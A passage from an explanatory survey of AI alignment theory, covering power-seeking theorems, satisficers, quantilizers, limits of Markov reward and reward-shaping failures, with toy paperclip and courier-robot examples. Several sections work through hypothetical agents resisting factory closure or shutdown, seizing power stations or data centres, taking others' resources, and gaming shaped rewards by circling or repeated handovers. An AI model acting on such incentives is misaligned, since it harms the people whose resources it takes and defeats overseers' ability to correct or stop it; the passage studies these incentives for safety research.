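A time window can still fail to stop an agent in two ways. An agent that doubts its clock may think that the window is still open. If it gives this a probability of 0.001, a check worth 0.05 inside the window is worth 0.00005 after it. That is too little to justify spending any significant time or resources, but an exact maximiser will keep checking if checks use none. An agent that knows the time perfectly also gains nothing by stopping, because all actions have the same value once the window has closed. If it breaks ties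 arbitrarily, it may do anything, including more checks. To make it stop, the designer has to give inactivity a small advantage.

A quota of ten million paperclips every year never ends, but it gives the system a reason to limit its checking. Seizing a power station to recount this year's paperclips could provoke a reaction that stops production in later years. Suppose the risk is one in a million and 100 more years of production are at stake, each worth as much as this year's. The expected loss from seizing the power station is then 0.0001. On the earlier figures, the ninth check gains about 0.0002 and the tenth slightly less than 0.0001, so the system would stop after nine if every check carried this risk.

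The later years also create an incentive that the ten-minute window does not. Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future has reason to keep operating so that it can work towards that goal. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that people close the factory for good. The system can then expect about 63 productive years out of the next 100. If it could make closure impossible, it would expect all 100. Trying to do so is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 63 per cent, even if failure ends production at once. The quota can therefore make resisting closure more attractive, even though it makes checks less attractive.

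### Cheap lunches

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of the incentive to take resources. The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent allocates resources to the regions and chooses an action in each. Each action changes its region's state and may use up or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions' final states, and the agent picks the best strategy that its resources allow.

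The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects its utility. A "cheap lunch" is a strategy within one region that never loses resources and at some point produces new ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate it with solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Their formal definition is stricter than this example suggests, because it requires every step to return at least the resources put in.

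Their first theorem concerns a cheap lunch that uses only resources the agent's best strategy leaves idle. If the cheap lunch lies in a region the agent is indifferent to, at least one best strategy takes resources from that region. Under the second theorem, if the new resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every best strategy takes resources from the region. The third theorem extends this to an agent that cares about the region, provided the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that events in the region could matter to it.

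Suppose the courier robot has enough charge to deliver eight parcels, and a neighbour's charged battery stands beside the depot. The robot can take the battery without using any charge, and with it can deliver all ten parcels. Its objective counts only parcels delivered. By the second theorem, every best plan takes something from the neighbour. If the objective also included a penalty of one parcel for disturbing the neighbour's property, the gain of two parcels would still outweigh it. With a penalty of three, the robot would score 7 with the battery and 8 without it, so it would leave the battery alone.

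A second battery is useless to a robot that can already deliver everything. The second theorem then doesn't apply, though by the first theorem taking the battery is still one of the best plans if doing so uses up nothing else. The model leaves out uncertainty, which the argument about 32 paperclips depends on. The battery would be useful again if the robot could use it to drive back and check its deliveries.

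Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their results with a "Bit Universe", in which each region contains a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to switch a bit between 0 and 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and it may give some regions more weight than others. Suppose people live in a region with the bits 101 and want it to stay that way, and the only other region contains 000. If the agent gives the people's region no weight, it burns their three bits and uses the energy to turn the other region into 111. If each 1 in their region counts double, it burns bits elsewhere to change their region to 111, which the people didn't want either.

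Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue from this that a powerful system with no preferences about people would leave them alone only if it would lose more than it gained by taking their resources, which they consider implausible on a planet where each square metre receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. It might trade with people, but only while trade brought in more than taking their resources would.

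The theorems assume an agent that knows the consequences of every action and finds the best of all possible strategies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system can do this. They still expect a sufficiently powerful system that approximates maximisation to take the resources if it can work out how, but their model cannot show when a system with limited abilities would start doing so.

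### What the theorems leave out

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) finds the results for indifferent agents unsurprising. He writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. But the argument that AI threatens humanity is supposed to cover a wide range of agents, including those that care about people. Only the third theorem applies to agents that care about people. It shows that they will sometimes move resources from one place to another, as most people do, but not that they would take enough to leave humanity permanently powerless.

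Thorstad also objects that such models combine great capability with very simple preferences. An agent clever enough to overcome human opposition might also recognise moral reasons against doing so, and its designers could give a large weight to the region where people live. In the small Bit Universe above, doubling that weight protected the people's bits from burning but also led the agent to rewrite them, so a large weight helps only if the objective measures what the people want.

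He suggests several other remedies, which can be tested on the example with the paperclip checks. One is to cap utility. A cap makes extreme trade-offs less attractive, but the goal of 32 paperclips already has a maximum utility of 1, and that does not end the checking. Another is risk aversion, which can be expressed by scoring a plan by the square of its probability of success. The seventh check then adds about 0.0016 to the score instead of 0.0008, so the system makes seven checks instead of six.

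A third remedy works better here. Thorstad proposes multiplying the utility of an act by the probability that people would judge it not to be catastrophic. After six checks the system has a success probability of about 0.998. Suppose it could raise this to 0.999 by seizing a data centre, and estimates a 0.99 probability that people would judge the seizure not to be catastrophic. The seizure then scores about 0.989, which is less than 0.998, so the system stops. The gains from late checks are so small that a slight penalty outweighs them, provided that the system estimates people's judgement correctly.

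Thorstad makes similar objections to a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which bears directly on whether an agent would allow itself to be switched off. Turner and colleagues count possible reward functions. Suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of five states, one of which is being switched off, and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The agent then prefers one of the other four states with probability 4/5. For the same reason, most reward functions in their more general model favour keeping options open.

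In reply, Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 20 states in the simplified example, it contains the highest reward with probability 20/24, so most agents would go there. Either designers can use this trick to make agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that the 20 states are much the same and value them alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what the agent will do. The objection weakens the general claim about most reward functions, but it doesn't affect an agent whose particular objective gives it a reason to stay on.

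### What it means to promote a goal

Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions an earlier step, Bostrom's assumption that acquiring extreme amounts of resources "promotes" almost any goal. On one common account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline would, but that baseline cannot always be doing nothing. Sharadin imagines an applicant who will get a job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing obviously promotes his goal, yet it cannot make success more likely than doing nothing does.

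Sharadin's preferred solution is to compare two actions. Doing $A$ rather than $B$ promotes goal $G$ if

$$P(G \mid A) > P(G \mid B).$$

Applying this to Bostrom's argument produces two claims. The first is that, for almost any goal, acquiring extreme resources rather than none improves the chance of success. This is plausible, but it implies danger only if the agent has to choose between those two options. The second is that extreme resources are better than moderate ones. This would be more alarming, but Sharadin considers it false for many goals. For example, somebody who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

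On another account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better. An agent that wants to count every grain of sand on a beach promotes its goal with each grain it counts. Acquiring more machines does not in itself make the world fit the goal better, even if the machines would help the agent count.

The gum example includes the words "right now", so its deadline leaves no time to use the million dollars. For a goal without a deadline, the two probabilities may not be exactly equal. If an agent with moderate resources succeeds with probability 0.998 and one with vast resources with probability 0.999, the inequality holds. This is Bostrom's argument about checking again. Sharadin thinks any such reasons are likely to be very weak. This weakness matters a great deal for an agent with other aims, but not for an exact maximiser that has none.

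Sharadin's reply for goals without a natural end, such as calculating the digits of pi, is more persuasive. Even if vast resources would help, getting them is difficult, and the attempt can fail in ways that a modest effort would not. An attempt with a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent is a poor way to gain a tenth of a percentage point of certainty about 32 paperclips. Whether the agent should try depends on the probabilities, as Gallow also argues, and these may change as the agent becomes more capable.

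### Agents that accept "good enough"

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the idea of limiting how hard an agent optimises comes from Simon's satisficing. Suppose the paperclip system accepts any plan with at least a 0.99 probability of success. Three checks give 0.9875, which is too low, but four give 0.99375, so the system does not need a fifth.

When four checks are enough, the satisficer's rule does not favour four over a thousand. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that building a powerful sub-agent to pursue the goal is a sure way to satisfice. A satisficer's restraint is unstable in that sense, because it can turn itself into a maximiser, or hand the work to one, without breaking its own rule. What it does depends on which acceptable plan it finds first. A designer could make it choose the acceptable plan that takes the least effort, but it would then be minimising effort, and the outcome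 would depend on what the measure of effort leaves out.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer chooses at random among good options. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the danger of maximising with a system that has to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

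The designer supplies a fraction $q$ and a base distribution $P$, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted way of behaving, such as that of human workers. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top actions that together have probability $q$ under $P$, and draws one of these at random in proportion to $P$. With $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ shrinks it comes closer to choosing the best action that has nonzero probability under $P$.

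Taylor's original definition breaks ties at the cut-off arbitrarily. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formula that avoids this. Each action $x$ above the cut-off gets probability $P(x)/q$, actions below it get 0, and actions exactly at the cut-off share the remaining probability in proportion to $P$.

Suppose human workers check their paperclips as often as the second column shows, and that all these checks are free to the system.

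| Checks | Human workers | Quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 49% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |

The two most thorough options make up 5 per cent of the workers' behaviour, and half of the cases with three checks bring the total to 10 per cent. Multiplying each share by ten gives the third column. The maximiser always makes a thousand checks, while the quantilizer does so one time in a hundred.

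The formula also limits the harm that the designer has not foreseen. No action is more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution. For any cost $c(x)$ that is never negative, the expected cost for the quantilizer, whose probabilities are $Q(x)$, therefore satisfies

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,c(x) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_x P(x)\,c(x).$$

If the option of a thousand checks causes 100 units of harm and the other options cause none, the expected harm is 0.1 for the human workers, 1 for the quantilizer and 100 for the maximiser. The bound on the quantilizer's expected harm holds even though the options were ranked without considering harm.

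*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random choice is probably safe, whereas a search for the most extreme apple may find only bad ones. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. The bound is relative to the base distribution, so if ordinary behaviour already has a high expected cost, a limit of ten times that cost is not reassuring.

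The guarantee weakens when the agent quantilizes each step separately. With $q = 0.1$, a harmful sequence of ten actions can become up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base distribution. Choosing whole sequences at once limits the factor to 10, but the agent then needs a trusted distribution over entire plans.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also objects that limiting optimisation hurts performance, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where full effort would be harmless. It argues that the added safety would probably not justify this loss. For instance, a quantilizer that imitates human workers cannot choose a brilliant plan that those workers would never choose. The paper is more favourable to limiting the planning horizon, so that outcomes beyond a certain time do not influence training. Like the ten-minute window, this is meant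 to remove the incentive for long schemes while leaving the agent free to do well in the short term.

### Aspirations in expectation

A designer can also set a target that is possible to overshoot. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) takes up Simon's term for planners that meet aspirations for several quantities on average instead of maximising one. If the aspiration for the paperclip system is a success probability of exactly 0.99, it can make three checks with probability 0.6 and four with probability 0.4:

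$$0.6 \times 0.9875 + 0.4 \times 0.99375 = 0.99.$$

A fifth check would take the system further from its target, so unlike a satisficer it has a reason to stop. It also does not need to verify that it has hit the target, because a probability of 0.99 describes its own estimate. If the target were exactly 32 paperclips, the system could always be uncertain whether it had succeeded, because that depends on the state of the world.

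But very different policies can have the same averages. Suppose the courier company aspires to deliver six parcels in 40 minutes. Tossing a coin between plan 1 and plan 2 achieves this on average, but so does a 40-minute shortcut that delivers ten parcels with probability 0.6 and otherwise none. The company can add an aspiration for how much the number of parcels varies, but a policy that meets both aspirations may still damage something that neither covers. The planner also needs a way to choose among the policies that qualify. If it picks the one that scores highest on another measure, such as safety, it becomes a maximiser of that measure.

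## What a single reward number cannot express (since 2021)

A planner with aspirations for several quantities has to track several numbers. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, usually uses only one, the reward. In 2004 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the field, stated the assumption behind this as the reward hypothesis, according to which any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total reward.

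The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $R(s, a, s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. The score of a policy $\pi$ is its expected discounted sum of rewards,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

A reward of this form is a Markov reward, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. One point for every parcel delivered is a Markov reward, but a bonus for the tenth parcel of the day is one only if the state includes a count of the parcels delivered so far.

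### Exactly one spare key

Testing the hypothesis first requires deciding what counts as a goal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who must choose rewards that will make a learning agent, Bob, perform a task she has in mind. She may define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (the sequences of states and actions that a policy can produce). Abel and colleagues prove that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

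A small example with the courier robot has the same structure as theirs. The robot passes house 1 and then house 2, and at each it can leave a spare key or drive on. The neighbours want it to leave exactly one key, at either house. Suppose the state records only which house the robot is at. Let $x_L$ and $x_D$ be the rewards for leaving a key and driving on at house 1, and $y_L$ and $y_D$ those at house 2.

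| At house 1 | At house 2 | Score | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave key | drive on | $x_L + \gamma y_D$ | yes |
| drive on | leave key | $x_D + \gamma y_L$ | yes |
| leave key | leave key | $x_L + \gamma y_L$ | no |
| drive on | drive on | $x_D + \gamma y_D$ | no |

The scores of the two acceptable policies add up to $x_L + x_D + \gamma(y_L + y_D)$, and so do the scores of the two unacceptable ones. So the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever the rewards and the discount factor.

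If the neighbours would accept two keys as well as one, no reward can make the three acceptable policies tie without giving the fourth, leaving no key, the same score. A reward of one point per key ranks all three above the fourth, which Abel and colleagues treat as a weaker way of expressing the task. But a robot that maximises this reward will always leave two keys.

### Finding a reward when one exists

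Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It works because a policy's score is linear in the rewards. To compute the score, we multiply the reward for each action in each state by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action there, then add up the products. The requirement that one policy score at least $\varepsilon$ more than another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming, a standard method, can solve many such inequalities together.

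Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares each one only with its unacceptable neighbours, which differ from it in a single state, because comparing every pair of policies would take too long. With ten states and four actions, there are more than a million policies that choose a fixed action in each state, but each has at most 30 such neighbours.

This is enough because any policy can be turned into a best policy by changing one state's action at a time, with each change raising the score. Suppose every acceptable policy scores higher than every unacceptable neighbour. Improvements that start from an acceptable policy then never leave the acceptable set, so the best policy is acceptable. Improvements that start from an unacceptable policy must therefore eventually reach the acceptable set, and the last policy before they do is a neighbour. The starting policy scores no higher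 than that neighbour, so it scores lower than every acceptable policy.

The algorithm makes the acceptable policies tie and looks for the largest possible $\varepsilon$. If this maximum is 0, as in the spare key example, no suitable reward exists. Abel and colleagues applied the algorithm to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. Failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Since the sets were random, the results do not show how often designers will have this problem with tasks they care about.

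### Five conditions

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define a goal as a set of preferences over histories, including histories that occur only with some probability. They prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences exactly when five conditions hold. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or the two are equally good.
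- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this remains true when the same chance of C replaces part of each.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

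The last condition gives the value of a history, $u$, the form of a discounted sum:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with step $t$ in front. The discount may vary from step to step, so this result covers more goals than the usual fixed factor does.

The spare key example violates temporal indifference. Driving past house 2 is better than leaving a key there if the robot has already left one at house 1, but worse if it drove past house 1. A factor between 0 and 1 can shrink the difference between these two continuations but cannot change which one is better.

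Without temporal indifference, the first four conditions still guarantee a reward that depends on the whole history. The reward for each step is how much the step changes the value of the history so far. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate values cancel out, as they did when over-subscription planners treated lost utility as an action cost. But the agent, or whoever supplies the reward, may then need to remember the whole past.

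Limits on averages can violate independence. Suppose the company wants as many parcels delivered as possible, but the robot may work at most 60 minutes a day on average. Plan 2 delivers eight parcels in 60 minutes. It is better than plan 3, which delivers ten in 120 minutes and so breaks the limit. If the robot stays at the depot on half of all days under either plan, plan 2 averages four parcels in 30 minutes and plan 3 averages five in 60. Both are now within the limit, so plan 3 is better.

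A lexicographic order violates continuity. If arriving matters more than speed, a delivery in 10 minutes is better than one in 60, and both are better than no delivery. Continuity requires some gamble between the 10-minute delivery and no delivery to be exactly as good as the certain 60-minute one. But every such gamble is worse, however small the risk of no delivery.

Such examples count against the hypothesis only if the goals are reasonable. A defender could argue that the 60-minute limit stands in for a cost that rises with working time, and that a company that stated this cost directly would have consistent preferences. This is plausible if the cost is wages, but less so if the limit comes from a contract or a law.

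### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies correctly, which is stricter than requiring it to rank the right policy first. They do so because a learning program in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones. They apply this standard to three classes of task.

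The first is tasks with several objectives. Suppose the courier can take ten parcels to the north district or ten to the south, and the company wants the worse-served district to receive as many as possible on average. Always going north gives the districts 10 and 0 parcels, and always going south gives them 0 and 10. Tossing a coin gives each district 5 on average, so it is the best policy. But whatever rewards the two trips earn, the coin toss's average reward is halfway between them, so it can never be higher than both.

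Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can combine several rewards only if a weighted sum of them gives the same ranking. Weighted sums cannot select some plans, such as the courier's plan 4, and the theorem shows that a more sophisticated Markov reward would not solve this problem. This is again because scores are linear. If the ranking depends only on a policy's average performance on each objective, policies with the same averages must tie. The score must then be a linear function of those averages, which is a weighted sum plus a constant.

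The theorem covers lexicographic orders, maximising the lowest-scoring objective, meeting as many minimums as possible, and maximising one quantity subject to a minimum for another. Markov rewards cannot express any of these except in special cases, such as when one objective always gives the lowest value.

#### Risk

Some users prefer 5 points for certain to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists represent this caution with a utility function that flattens out, such as the square root. The certain 5 points then score 2.24, while the gamble scores 1.66 on average.

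If each parcel is worth a point and we ignore discounting, the first parcel would have to earn 1 and the fifth only $\sqrt{5} - \sqrt{4} \approx 0.24$ for the total reward to be the square root of the points. The action is the same both times, so a Markov reward cannot distinguish them unless the state includes a count. Skalse and Abate prove a general version for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, the totals under one equal a positive constant times the totals under the other, plus another constant, so one cannot be a flattened version of the other. Flattening may be possible in a particular environment, for instance if every state can be reached by only one route, but the designer would have to know the environment in detail.

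This result qualifies a 2021 claim by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, as quoted in a reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). Weighted combinations are exactly what Markov rewards can represent. Attitudes to risk generally require the state to include the total reward so far, and some require more.

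A penalty for variance is an example. In a case described by Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the objective is the average total minus a large enough multiple of the total's variance, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They point out that adding the first reward to the state solves this problem.

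It solves the problem of choosing the best policy here, but the variance penalty also violates independence. Suppose the penalty is 3 times the variance. A certain 1 then scores 1, which is better than a certain 0. If we mix each equally with a certain 0, the first becomes an even chance of 1 or 0, which scores $0.5 - 3 \times 0.25 = -0.25$, while the second remains a certain 0 and scores 0. The preference has reversed, so no reward can reproduce this ranking as an expected sum, even with a complete memory.

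#### What the robot could have done

"Always be able to return to the depot" is what Skalse and Abate call a modal task. It concerns what is possible, so the robot can satisfy it without returning. In a familiar town, the designer can list the streets with no way back and penalise the robot for entering them. But if the council opens an exit from one of these streets, the robot is penalised for harmless behaviour, and if it closes an exit elsewhere, the list is incomplete.

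Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has an equivalent ordinary reward in each particular environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the task depends on the environment only trivially. Abel and colleagues found a similar difficulty when a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies. Such a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no reward that suits them all. A single reward fails because it cannot depend on the transition probabilities. A function that takes these probabilities as an input can express a modal task with a single number.

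### "Eventually reach A and never enter B"

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes whole runs with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", much like the trajectory preferences in PDDL3. A run either satisfies an LTL formula or does not, and a policy's value is the probability that its run satisfies the formula. Writing a formula is often easier than choosing rewards, so researchers have tried to translate formulas into rewards that existing learning programs can maximise.

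Suppose the courier must eventually reach a customer's house (A) and never enter deep water (B). It can cross a ford, which takes a minute and ends in deep water with probability 0.1. It can also wait at a bridge gate that opens each minute with probability $p$, and if the gate opens, the courier reaches the house that minute. As long as $p$ is above 0, waiting succeeds with probability 1, so it is the better policy.

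Now give the robot a reward of 1 for arriving, with a discount factor of 0.99 per minute. The ford scores 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, and waiting scores

$$\frac{0.99p}{1 - 0.99(1-p)}.$$

At $p = 0.09$ this is 0.899 and the robot waits, but at $p = 0.08$ it is 0.888 and the robot takes the ford. Changing the transition probability $p$ by one percentage point reverses the robot's choice, although waiting is still certain to succeed and the ford still fails one time in ten.

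Freire and Delgado showed that no single penalty or discount factor works for all problems, so changing these values only makes the failure occur in different problems. For example, with a discount factor of 0.999, the robot waits at $p = 0.08$ but takes the ford at $p = 0.008$.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no discounted reward avoids this. The idea of their proof also applies to the gate. If $p$ is 0, the gate never opens, so a suitable reward must score the ford higher than waiting by some margin. Raising $p$ from 0 to a tiny positive number barely changes the discounted score for waiting, because the gate will probably open only in the distant future, where rewards count for almost nothing. The ford therefore still scores higher, even though the probability that waiting succeeds has jumped from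 0 to 1. The argument also holds for rewards that depend on the whole history.

A designer who knows the probabilities can avoid the wrong choice by setting the discount factor close enough to 1. This is not possible when the robot has to learn the probabilities, as is usual in reinforcement learning.

### What memory repairs

A reward machine lets the reward depend on earlier events. It is a finite automaton, like those that track PDDL3's temporal preferences, and the rewards it outputs can depend on its internal state. The learning program treats the environment state and machine state together as one state, so the reward becomes Markov again and ordinary algorithms apply.

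For the spare key, a machine that counts "none", "one" or "two" is enough. It gives a reward of 1 after house 2 if the count is "one" and 0 otherwise. The two acceptable policies then score $\gamma$ and the other two score 0.

Another solution is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be picked out by some set of Markov rewards. The spare key task needs two rewards, each with a minimum total. The first gives 1 for every key left, and its total must be at least $\gamma$. The second gives −1 for every key left, and its total must be at least −1. Only the policies that leave exactly one key meet both minimums. This works only if the robot does not randomise. A robot that tosses a coin at each house also meets both minimums on average, but half the time it leaves either no key or two keys.

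Memory alone does not help with the bridge, because the rewards are still discounted. Alur and colleagues show that reward machines can express goals of reaching or avoiding something if the score is the long-run average reward per step. One machine with the states "on the way", "arrived" and "failed" can handle both parts of the courier's goal. It gives a reward of 1 for each minute in "arrived", and entering deep water moves it to "failed" for good. A run that reaches the house and never enters deep water averages 1, and any other run averages 0, so the expected average equals the probability of success. The drawback is that this score ignores speed, so a gate that opens after a year is as good as one that opens at once.

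Even long-run averages do not work for every formula. Suppose the robot must keep returning to the depot. One policy is certain to return once every thousand steps. Another stays at the depot with probability 0.99 and otherwise never returns. If each step at the depot earns one point, the first policy averages 0.001 points per step and the second 0.99, so the reward favours the policy that might fail. Alur and colleagues prove that every fixed reward machine with long-run averages gets some such case wrong. They leave open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could do better.

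A designer can also build a reward machine whose best policy is not the best one for the task, as Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) note in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*. In their example, an agent in a Minecraft-like world has to build a bridge. It can make an iron bridge from wood and iron in a factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass in a toolshed. If a planner supplies only the iron-bridge plan and the designer turns it into a machine, an agent next to the grass and the toolshed will still go looking for iron.

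Varricchione and colleagues instead generate a machine from all the partial-order plans for a goal. These plans fix the order of two actions only where it matters. They prove that the best policy for this machine earns at least as much reward as the best policy for a machine built from any single plan. In their tests on three tasks, agents using the combined machine earned more. The number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions, although the planning description is usually much smaller than the environment.

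### From restricted rewards to any number

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 formalisms for specifying an objective. It counts one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. Five of the formalisms form a sequence in which each can express everything the one before it can, and more.

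| What determines the ranking | An aim that the rows above cannot express |
|---|---|
| Discounted Markov reward | – |
| Discounted reward machine | Leave exactly one spare key |
| Any function of the whole run, averaged | Maximise the probability of eventually reaching A and never entering B |
| Any number for each policy | Succeed at least half the time, with no credit for more |
| Any ranking, with or without numbers | Put success strictly before speed |

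The first two limits concern the form of the reward. Adding a memory removes the first, and dropping discounting removes the second. In both cases one number per run is still enough, and the planner can still maximise the average of that number.

The limit on the third row comes from averaging. If successful runs have a higher value than failed ones, the average keeps rising with the probability of success and cannot level off at one half. An expected reward therefore cannot express the requirement in Roche and colleagues' 2026 method, where the user sets a minimum success rate. A number assigned to the whole policy can express it, for example 1 if the policy meets the minimum and 0 if it does not.

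Subramani and colleagues prove that one Markov reward can express any function of the whole run, provided that the designer may apply an arbitrary function to each run's total before averaging. For example, if there are at most eight kinds of step, the designer can give each its own reward from 1 to 8 and set the discount factor to 0.1. A run that begins with steps 3, 1 and 5 then has a total that begins 3.15, and the later digits record the rest of the run. Because the total records every step, a function of the total can depend on the whole history. But that function may change abruptly with tiny changes in the total, which makes it hard to optimise. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive formalisms efficiently in general.

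Outside this sequence, one formalism is not always more expressive than another. LTL, long-run average reward and discounted reward machines can each express something that the other two cannot. LTL cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, because each run either satisfies the formula or does not. Long-run averages cannot distinguish policies that differ only in their early steps. Discounted reward machines cannot represent a sudden jump in value, such as the one between a gate that never opens and one that opens very rarely.

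The last row of the table is the only one that no single number can express. By Debreu's argument, no real-valued function can represent a strict priority for success over speed when both vary continuously.

A single number also cannot represent goals that leave some options unranked. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points to this limit and recommends openness to other ways of describing an agent's goals. Wellman and Doyle's goals, for example, do not rank a plan that delivers parcels 1 to 4 against one that delivers parcels 3 to 10. Giving the two plans equal scores would not represent this, because adding parcel 5 to the first plan improves it and so would have to raise its score above the second plan's. The two plans would still be unranked, because the improved plan lacks parcels 6 to 10.

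## Badly encoded objectives in practice (studies up to 2026)

In the courier's spare key and bridge examples, whole classes of reward fail whatever numbers the designer picks. In other cases a suitable objective exists, but the designer writes down a different one. The robot then does something nobody wanted, though bad planning or training can also cause this. We can tell these causes apart by scoring the unwanted and intended behaviours under the objective as written. If the unwanted behaviour scores higher, the encoding is at fault, and a better planner will be more likely to find that behaviour. If the intended behaviour scores higher, the encoding ranks the two correctly and the fault is in the planning or training.

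### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a target. The target was 1,000 metres away, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), and the program used one neural network for balance and another for steering. An untrained program rarely reaches the target, so a reward given only there provides almost nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore often add rewards along the way to guide the program, a method called shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for riding towards the target.

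In their first experiments, they did not penalise the bicycle for riding away from the goal, and it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations* and reproduces the effect in a row of positions. Each move in either direction costs 1, except the final move into the goal, which earns 100. The bicycle starts three moves from the goal, so riding straight there scores −1 − 1 + 100 = 98. If each move towards the goal except the final one earns 3 extra points, moving forward earns 2 and moving back still costs 1, so going forward and back once gains a point.

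| Ride | Score without the bonus | Score with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 98 | 104 |
| Forward and back once, then to the goal | 96 | 105 |
| Forward and back 10 times, then to the goal | 78 | 114 |
| Forward and back 100 times, then to the goal | −102 | 204 |

The bonus reverses the ranking. It also leaves the problem without a best ride, because one more detour always adds a point. Free refuelling had the same effect for Fox and Long's truck.

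Discounting can hide the flaw. With a discount factor of 0.99 per move, the direct ride scores about 102 and going back and forth forever scores about 51, so the best policy rides to the goal and a designer testing the reward with this factor would see nothing wrong. With a factor of 0.996, the scores are about 103 and 126, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward had reinforced the circling. The program had learned what the reward encoded, so more training would not have helped.

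The PDDL counter `parcels-delivered` has the same weakness if the courier robot can also take a parcel back from a customer and the domain's author forgets to lower the counter when it does. The robot can then hand over one parcel a hundred times and score 100.

### Rewards that cancel on the way back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of shaping to the form of the extra reward. Their remedy gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

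$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In Klassen's row, the potentials of the four positions before the goal are 0, 3, 6 and 9. Without discounting, a move forward gains 3 and a move back loses 3. A detour therefore adds no net bonus, and its moves still subtract 2 from the total.

The same cancellation works on any route. Over the first $n$ moves, the discounted extra rewards add up to

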